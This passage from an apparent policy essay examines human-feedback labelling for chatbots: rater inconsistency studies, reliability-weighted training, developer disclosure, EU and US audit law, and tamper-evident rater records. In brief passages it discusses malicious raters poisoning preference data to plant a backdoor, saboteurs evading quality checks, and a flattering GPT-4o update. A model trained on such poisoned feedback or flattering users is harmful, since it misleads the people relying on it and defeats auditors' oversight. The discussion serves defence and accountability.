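Buyl and colleagues overstate the case when they call such choices arbitrary. Anthropic had let its raters use their own intuitions, so they broke no rule by departing from these 21 principles. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the principles. When GPT-4o chose between the answers in Anthropic's data, it departed from the agreed verdict in only 0.65 per cent of cases, but this does not prove that its judgment was good, because GPT-4o had also produced the verdicts.

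The departures largely persisted after training. On Anthropic's data, three reward models went against the agreed principles in 21 to 23 per cent of cases, about three-quarters of the raters' rate. Random mistakes should partly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of labels, so this rate suggests that many of the departures followed a pattern.

This kind of analysis works on pooled labels, and an auditor could repeat it on any preference dataset with a written list of principles. But like a pooled total of influence scores, it can't show whether the departures come from all the raters or only a few.

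### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater may also have no opinion to record. Ghafouri and colleagues start from survey research. Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had answered to be cooperative. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different answer.

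To look for this in human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues needed datasets in which the same person judged the same or similar material more than once. They note that the more widely used preference datasets rarely allow this. They chose PRISM, in which people score a model's answers on a scale up to 100, and the *PluriHarms* (2026) dataset, in which 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

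Software found pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36 per cent of 673 pairs were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is less clear because the main results give 20 per cent of 683 pairs, while an appendix gives 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

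The researchers then read 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model. One rater had scored an ordinary polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave no basis for a real preference, and that in 14 the rater had probably formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and could have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications are interpretations, and PRISM raters scored answers within conversations, so the same reply may have fitted one conversation better than another.

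PluriHarms compared prompts that made the same request in different words. The results for three such pairs show how much pooled scores can reveal.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose own scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in a commercial app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
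| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The average scores for the reactor prompts differ by 15 points, so an auditor could see the effect of the wording without knowing who gave which score. For the app, the averages are almost identical, although more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points. Some raised their scores and others lowered them, so with about 90 raters per prompt the changes cancel out, and an auditor could detect them only by linking each person's two scores. When a comparison has only one rater, as most of InstructGPT's did, there are no other ratings to offset such a change in its label.

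### What happened when the inconsistent raters left

The finding about changed harm verdicts uses a broader measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For every rater with at least five scores in a theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same size from all that rater's scores)

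Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores on privacy vary as much as a random handful of that rater's scores, and a ratio well below 1 means the privacy scores are closer together. Most raters had ratios below 1. The ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this gap between the halves as the shift in mean ratings after filtering out inconsistent raters. If both halves gave the same number of scores, the overall average would be midway between theirs, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

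The published figure of 18.6 per cent for harm verdicts reversed by filtering may also combine two separate comparisons. In the simulation described in the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and classed it as harmful or harmless by majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The total of 28 is about 18.6 per cent if the dataset has roughly 150 prompts. In that case, removing the inconsistent raters would change about 11 per cent of verdicts, which is still a large share for a dataset that might be used to decide what a model refuses to answer.

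It is less certain that the ratio measures inconsistency. *PluriHarms* chose prompts to cover the whole range from harmless to harmful, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores. Suppose five privacy prompts run from a question about a chief executive's degree to a request for help with stalking. A rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a variance of 800. Another who scores them 80, 80, 85, 90 and 90 has a variance of 20. If random sets of each person's scores have a variance of 800, their ratios are 1 and 0.025. The measure would class the first rater as much less consistent, though perhaps only that rater read the prompts carefully. The finding that consistent raters are stricter might partly reflect people who give high scores to every prompt on an alarming subject. The comparison of reworded prompts doesn't have this problem.

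Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio from age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits, and found that none of these explained much of it. A developer therefore couldn't screen out such raters by their background, and an auditor couldn't learn from a table describing the workforce how stable its judgments were. To measure that stability, a developer has to repeat items and link each person's answers, as in the test that Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000, and recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater.

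None of this requires raters' names. *PluriHarms* collected no personally identifying information and released its data in anonymised form, but a pseudonymous ID was enough to group the scores by rater.

Repeating items would not detect a rater who makes the same mistake each time. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while judging different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train a model on the filtered data, and they say it remains open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

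### Training on weighted labels

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimisation, estimates each rater's reliability with a form of the Dawid-Skene model in which the true verdict can be answer A, answer B or a tie. It uses those estimates to infer the most probable verdict for each pair of answers, and discards pairs for which that verdict is a tie.

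The remaining pairs don't all count equally in training. Let p be the share of the votes for answer A, with ties left out and each vote weighted by the rater's reliability. The method calculates

disagreement H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

training weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

H is 0 when all the raters agree and 1 when the weighted vote is split evenly. As H goes from 0 to 1, tanh(H) rises from 0 to about 0.76. With five equally reliable raters, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the vote is unanimous, 0.64 if it is four to one and 0.51 if it is three to two. The wedding poem would probably get a low weight, because people disagree about tact.

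Huang and colleagues used two datasets with several raters per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and IDs for its 227 raters. The part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreement has 11,824 pairs and no rater IDs, so the researchers treated each annotation's position in the list as a separate rater. The "6 annotators" they report for this dataset are six positions, each of which may contain the work of many people.

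They trained small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two variants, SimPO and IPO. Two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, then measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points, corrected for answer length.

| Training method | MultiPref, Llama | MultiPref, Qwen | HelpSteer2, Llama | HelpSteer2, Qwen |
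|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2.8 | +1.1 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| SimPO | +2.8 | +7.0 | +11.7 | +7.5 |
| IPO | +0.9 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

Across all benchmarks, scores improved in 32 of 36 comparisons and got worse in four. The paper marks 15 of the improvements as statistically significant, 10 of them for SimPO.

### Whether the real IDs mattered

The method helped at least as much on HelpSteer2, where the rater IDs were missing, as on MultiPref. The median gain across all scores was about 2.1 points on HelpSteer2 and 1.2 on MultiPref. At first sight, this weakens the case for requiring rater records.

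But the new method had more room to improve results on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training with SimPO had cut the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9 to 6.1 per cent. The new method raised it to 26.1 per cent, which was still lower than before the model was trained on HelpSteer2.

Part of the benefit may also come from steps that don't need rater IDs. On MultiPref, the method classed 29 per cent of pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent for a simple vote, so the models trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Dropping contested pairs could help regardless of who judged them. Huang and colleagues tested one such filter, which removed labels that raters had marked as unsure. It achieved about half of the new method's gain for the Llama model on Arena-Hard, but only a fifth on AlpacaEval 2 after the length correction.

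Another of the researchers' tests gives some support to reliability estimates. When they removed the estimates and kept only the weighting by agreement, the Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref did no better overall than one trained in the ordinary way. Keeping the estimates without the weighting preserved most of the gain. But the estimation step also decides which pairs to discard, so the test doesn't show how much the IDs contributed.

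The positions in HelpSteer2 may also be informative. If different people had filled them at random, all six should look about equally reliable, but the estimated scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. Perhaps some positions were used only for difficult pairs. A position's score would then depend on the difficulty of the pairs as well as on the raters, and an estimate based on position could be useful without measuring anyone's reliability.

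A fairer test would train on MultiPref three times: with the real IDs, with positions in their place, and with the real IDs shuffled at random. If all three models did equally well, a developer wouldn't need rater IDs to get this improvement. The HelpSteer2 result shows that the method can work without real IDs, but until someone runs this test, it remains unclear whether real IDs would make it work better.

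An auditor would gain little from the stand-ins even then. A label such as "position 4" doesn't identify a person, so the auditor can't ask the rater about a strange choice, check their medical qualifications or remove all of their work. Data linked to real IDs also needs careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues found that the MultiPref raters with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labelled very few pairs, so the scores reflected a lack of data more than poor work.

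The method also fits some of Coyne's roles better than others. It assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference and treats disagreement as a sign of weak evidence. That is reasonable for a question about geometry. But if raters are supposed to represent a divided public, giving less weight to the questions they disagree on discards part of what the developer asked them for.

### What an average can hide

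Developers can describe rater quality without revealing anything about individuals. They can publish how often labels match a reference set, how many raters passed a test, and what qualifications the workforce has. These figures are useful, but each can miss a fault that only labels linked to raters would reveal.

| Published figure | Fault it could hide |
|---|---|
| 90% of labels match the reference set | Nine raters match 97% of the time and a tenth matches 27% |
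| 95% of raters passed the medical test | The few who failed supplied half of the medical labels |
| The workforce includes 50 physicians | The physicians mostly rated poems |
| Half of the raters are women | Three men supplied most of the labels |
| Raters agree with one another 73% of the time | Some raters agree with themselves no more often than that |

A developer could avoid several of these faults by counting labels instead of people. "Physicians gave 92 per cent of the labels on medical answers" is much more informative than the number of physicians on the payroll, and it identifies nobody. But the developer needs a rater record to calculate that percentage, and an auditor needs access to the record to verify it. The developer could also publish the range across raters, as well as the average, for how closely their labels match the reference set.

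The more demanding figures matter only when the claim depends on them. A random sample can confirm an average, but it could miss a fault concentrated in one topic. Sampling each important topic separately would reduce that risk without requiring rater IDs.

### Testing the model instead

A developer could reply that rater quality doesn't matter if the finished model behaves well. For arithmetic, code and many factual questions, an auditor can check the model's answers against a calculation, a working program or a reference book. In these cases, the quality of the training labels matters mainly for explaining any failures.

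Testing works less well for flattery, harm and tact, because someone has to decide what counts as passing. If raters decide, the test can have the same weaknesses as the training data. Users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before its release liked it, so it would have passed a test based on their approval.

The harm verdicts from PluriHarms show how this could change a result. Suppose a model's refusals match the majority verdict on 95 of 100 test prompts. The auditor then removes the less consistent raters, and 11 verdicts flip. If the model had matched the old verdict on all 11, its score falls to 84. If the 11 include the five it had failed, its score falls only to 94. Another model that scored 90 on both sets of labels could then rank above or below the first, even though the first model has not changed.

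Replacing human raters with a model judge makes the difficulty harder to see but doesn't remove it, because developers usually justify the judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that high agreement means little on questions where the raters had no stable opinion. The improvements that Huang and colleagues report also came from automatic benchmarks, so they depend partly on how well those benchmarks reflect careful human judgment.

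An auditor can still make the test labels better than the training labels. A test needs far fewer labels, so the auditor can assign several raters to each prompt, repeat some items and check every rater's qualifications. The auditor also chooses the raters and can keep complete records from the start. Someone who trusts tests more than training records therefore has a strong reason to keep rater records for the test set, even if the developer's records are lost.

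Testing a model cannot support a claim that the public had authority over it. A chatbot's answers on immigration might match the average opinion in a national poll because a representative group decided them or because three employees guessed well. Only records of who took part and whether the company followed the participants' decisions could show which happened.

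## What a requirement could ask for, and what the law now asks

A developer's technical reports are a place to start when looking for who judged a chatbot's answers. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documents for six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen), looking for answers to ten questions about each. One was how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. Six were about the feedback: how raters gave it, where the prompts came from, how many preference labels there were, whether anyone filtered them, how training used them and whether the developer published them. The other three were what the objectives were, who chose them and which took priority when they conflicted.

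Fourteen of the survey's 60 entries have no answer: six for Gemma, five for Qwen, two for Gemini and one for Llama. That count makes disclosure look better than it is, because a single old paper can supply the answer for a whole model family. Everything the survey records about the people who rated GPT's answers comes from the 2022 InstructGPT paper, although the family includes models up to GPT-5. For three of the questions, the table gives the latest model for which Chalkidis found an answer.

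| Family | How the developer chose its raters | Number of preference labels | Filtering of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | InstructGPT (2022) | InstructGPT (2022) | InstructGPT (2022) |
| Claude | 2022 project in detail, Claude 4 (2025) in general terms | 2022 project | 2022 project |
| Gemini | Gemini 1, in general terms | No answer | No answer |
| Llama | Llama 2 (2023), for writers of demonstrations | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 4 (2025), in general terms |
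| Gemma | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Qwen | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Google's first Gemini report is a good example of an answer in general terms. It states that raters compared candidate answers and that reward models learned from their choices. It adds that Google considers diversity of age, gender presentation, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", which may or may not include preference labels, and that its data collection meets Google DeepMind's best practices. The report does not name the vendor, and Chalkidis found nothing about how Google screened or trained the raters, how many labels they gave or whether anyone removed some.

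Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline besides secrecy: developers turned their attention to reasoning and tool use, the methods for collecting human feedback may have changed little, and models took over much of the work. The survey is one person's reading of only what developers publish, and it stops at models from August 2025. A company that publishes nothing about its raters may still have a complete record of them that an auditor could inspect, so the next question is whether any law requires such a record.

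### Whether "provenance" covers human feedback

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document how they trained them, including, under Annex XI, the provenance of the training data. In ordinary use, the provenance of a label would include who gave it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code to help companies comply, covers provenance with a set of tick-boxes: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. A developer that bought the wedding poem's label from Vendor K could answer the provenance question by ticking the box for private datasets, without saying who gave the label.

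Human feedback falls under another item on the same form, which covers how the company obtained and selected its data, including "methods and resources used to annotate data". "Resources" could mean the vendor or the number of raters. But the recommended length for the whole answer is 300 words, which also has to cover synthetic data and the rights to third-party data. The company has to show this answer only to the EU's AI Office or national authorities, and only if they request it and state the purpose and legal basis of the request.

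Companies that sign the code must keep old versions of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. That duty covers the description of the data but not the underlying records, so a developer could keep a 300-word description of its raters for a decade and delete the rater IDs a week after training. The AI Office can request additional information it needs for its work, which might include a rater record if the developer still has one.

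The Act separately requires a public summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers alignment as well as pre-training. Datasets that people labelled for the developer, and human data from reinforcement learning, belong under "Other sources of data". The developer ticks yes or no and describes the data in its own words, but doesn't have to give the number of raters, their qualifications or the vendor. A few sentences could satisfy this part of the summary, although fines for an inadequate summary can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

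The template is stricter about AI feedback. A developer must name any commercially available model that generated its synthetic data and give some information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. This requirement is useful, because researchers who tried to trace flattery in Tülu 3 couldn't do so without the names of the models. But it wouldn't have solved their problem, because a list of models doesn't show which one wrote each answer.

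This imbalance follows from the summary's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and other people exercise their legal rights. Large developers must therefore list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training-data transparency, has a similar gap. It requires developers to publish the sources or owners of their datasets and the types of labels in them, but not who supplied the labels.

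*Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, proposes that the code also require the names of organisations that annotate data and details of the human work involved. Even that would identify the vendor but not the individual raters. "Provenance" in these texts therefore covers human feedback as a category of data, and none of them requires a developer to link a label to a rater.

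### What the new audit laws open to auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Comparable laws in California and New York require no such audit, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to 0 in May 2026, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments to the Senate's text. The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

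The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" to check whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework and public reports. Those materials could include training data. But the rules concern catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the audit does not cover faults such as flattering people about their poetry.

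A backdoor that helped someone build a biological weapon would be a catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. But a malicious rater changes the weights through a training run the company authorised, so it is unclear whether this rule would apply.

In practice, the company partly decides what its auditor can see. If it promises in its framework that no rater will supply more than 1 per cent of the labels on dangerous chemistry, the auditor needs the rater record to check the promise. If the framework doesn't mention raters, the auditor would have to argue that the record is necessary for some other reason. A regulator could close this gap by requiring every framework to cover the poisoning of human feedback.

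The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so the public should at least be able to find out whether the auditor examined the labels. However, the company can redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, which the company must keep for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

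California's Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law provides for independent organisations to assess AI systems under what Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls a voluntary framework. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version defined an audit as a check against state law or against an "advanced safety standard". If such a standard included rater records, only developers that chose this kind of assessment would have to produce them. Newsom also signed AB 1405 at the same time, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The register may make auditors more trustworthy without giving them access to more data.

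Companies made looser commitments the same month. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could run searches that people outside the company can't, but only on the databases that the company opens. A company could keep its promise to admit evaluators without giving them access to preference labels and rater IDs.

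### Four designs for a requirement

A stricter law could require signal records only, aggregate statistics about raters, pseudonymous rater records that auditors inspect on site, or identity records that the vendor keeps and opens only for cause. It could also combine these, and the stronger requirements make little sense without the signal records.

From signal records alone, an auditor can tell which datasets, guidelines, rewards and model judges affected a training run. That would have been enough to identify the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training. The auditor can also sample the labels and check them against the guidelines, but can't tell whether a fault came from one rater or from all of them.

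Aggregate statistics would add figures such as the largest share of labels from any one rater on each important topic, and how much raters vary in their agreement with a reference set. If no account supplied more than 0.1 per cent of the labels, and the developer calculated that figure honestly, an auditor could conclude that probably no single account supplied as much as the 2 per cent that planted a backdoor in one experiment. Even statistics can expose people in small groups. If one person supplied all the labels in Icelandic, for example, the figures for Icelandic describe that person.

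In an on-site inspection, the auditor would search the rater records on the developer's machines and take away only the results. The auditor could recalculate every published figure, add up influence scores by rater and read everything R-5093 labelled. Illinois already allows developers to insist on this kind of visit, with limits on copying and note-taking. But the auditor still couldn't tell whether R-5093 and R-6120 are the same person.

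The auditor would explain the suspicion and ask the vendor only whether the two IDs belong to one person. The vendor could answer from its identity records without revealing a name. Since the vendor might be at fault itself, the auditor should be able to see the evidence if the answer seems doubtful.

A rule that opens identity records only for cause makes it hard to check claims about raters' qualifications. To confirm that physicians rated the medical answers, an auditor has to verify the credentials of randomly chosen raters, without a reason to suspect any particular one. The law could also let auditors open the records of a small random sample. If 5 per cent of a large group of raters had false credentials, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

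| | Signal records only | Aggregate rater statistics | Pseudonymous records, inspected on site | Identity records, opened for cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Identifies the dataset, reward or model judge | Adds little | Separates one rater's habit from a shared one | Allows the vendor to question the rater |
| Poisoning | Shows which runs used a bad label | Shows whether one account had enough labels | Finds the account's other labels | Shows whether one person held several accounts |
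| Rater quality | Allows a check of sampled labels | Gives averages and ranges on trust | Allows the auditor to recalculate them and test consistency | Confirms qualifications, if the rule allows random samples |
| Privacy | Little risk to raters | Little risk, except in small groups | Exposes opinions if someone identifies a rater | Greatest risk to raters |
| Cost | Low | Low once the developer has rater IDs | Moderate, mostly the auditor's time | High, because of identity checks and disputes |

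These cost ratings are estimates. Storage adds little to the cost, since a 16-byte ID on each of a million labels takes up 16 megabytes. Checking that the IDs are genuine costs far more and subjects raters to extra monitoring.

### Objections from developers

Companies already resist requirements lighter than these. ODI reports that Meta declined to sign the EU code, citing concerns that it would stifle innovation. Developers could raise more specific objections to rater records.

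One objection is trade secrecy. Guidelines and the mix of subjects in a dataset can reveal what a company is working on, which is a good reason not to publish them. The European Commission accepted a similar argument when it exempted developers from disclosing the exact composition of their data. Secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse an inspection on the company's own premises under confidentiality terms. An auditor could confirm that no rater supplied more than 1 per cent of the labels without learning anything that would help a competitor. A claim of secrecy does more harm after the inspection, if the company uses it to redact an embarrassing finding.

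The developer may reply that it doesn't have the IDs, because its contract leaves them with the vendor. This is an obstacle for labels it has already bought, but it can make IDs a condition of the next purchase. Random IDs wouldn't help a rival poach the vendor's workers. For older data, a law could borrow a rule from the EU's template. If a developer can't recover information about a model that predates the requirement without disproportionate effort, it must state and justify the gap.

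Data protection law is a more serious constraint. A pseudonymous record still counts as personal data for anyone who can link it to a person, and a set of judgments about politics or religion is particularly sensitive. The developer can keep such records only if it has a lawful reason, limits who can use them and doesn't keep them indefinitely. A legal duty to keep rater records for audits would provide the reason and could set the time limit. The developer could also use group codes instead of individual IDs for the most sensitive prompts.

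Finally, the records could help an attacker. Someone who learned that three raters supplied most of the labels on explosives would know whom to bribe, and a saboteur who learned the threshold for a quality check could stay just below it. Thieves could also take raters' personal data, as they did from Mercor, which is one reason to store names separately from labels. Part of this danger exists even without the records, because those three raters have the same influence whether or not anyone counts their labels. The sensible response is to give the detailed figures to the auditor but leave them out of public reports.

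### What a tamper-evident record can prove

An auditor who inspects rater records two years after training needs some assurance that nobody has rewritten them since. The European Commission requires companies that sign its code to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations". Backups and ordinary access controls might be enough for that. Deliberate changes are harder to prevent, but a developer can make them detectable.

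The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. A developer can link the entries in a log by including each hash in the next:

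hash(n) = H( entry(n), hash(n − 1) )

Here H is the hash function and entry(n) is the nth entry. If someone changes the poem's entry from "A preferred" to "B preferred", its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A developer that controls the entire log could still change the entry and recalculate the rest, so it has to send the latest hash to an auditor or a regulator at regular intervals, perhaps every week. The recipient can't learn the labels from the hash's 64 characters, but if anyone later changes an entry made before the hash was sent, the recalculated hash will no longer match it.

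A developer can also arrange the hashes in a tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. To prove that the poem's entry belongs to a set of a million, the developer needs to supply only about 20 other hashes, one for each round of pairing. The auditor can check that entry without seeing anyone else's labels.

A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the data. Vendor K signs each batch with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the developer alters a label after delivery, the check fails. Vendor K also can't plausibly deny that it delivered the original batch, unless someone stole its key.

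Hashing a rater's name doesn't make the rater anonymous. Anyone with a list of 10,000 possible names could hash them all in a moment and look for a match, so IDs should be random, not derived from names. A permanent log conflicts with a duty to delete personal data. One solution is to store the rater's entry elsewhere, add a long random number to it, and put only the hash of the two together in the log. After the developer deletes the entry and the number, the hash remains, but nobody can practically connect it to a person.

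These methods protect a record only after someone hashes or signs it. If Vendor K put R-5093's ID on a label that R-6120 gave, or R-5093 copied a chatbot's verdict, the log would preserve the false entry. It also would not reveal that the vendor had left out a label from the start.

To check whether entries were true when recorded, an auditor has to compare them with other evidence. Payment records are useful because raters and vendors have their own reasons to keep them accurate. If Vendor K billed the developer for 10,000 labels and the log contains 9,400, someone should be able to explain the other 600. The auditor could also work briefly as an ordinary rater, keep a private note of each choice, and later check that those labels appear in the log unchanged and under the right ID.
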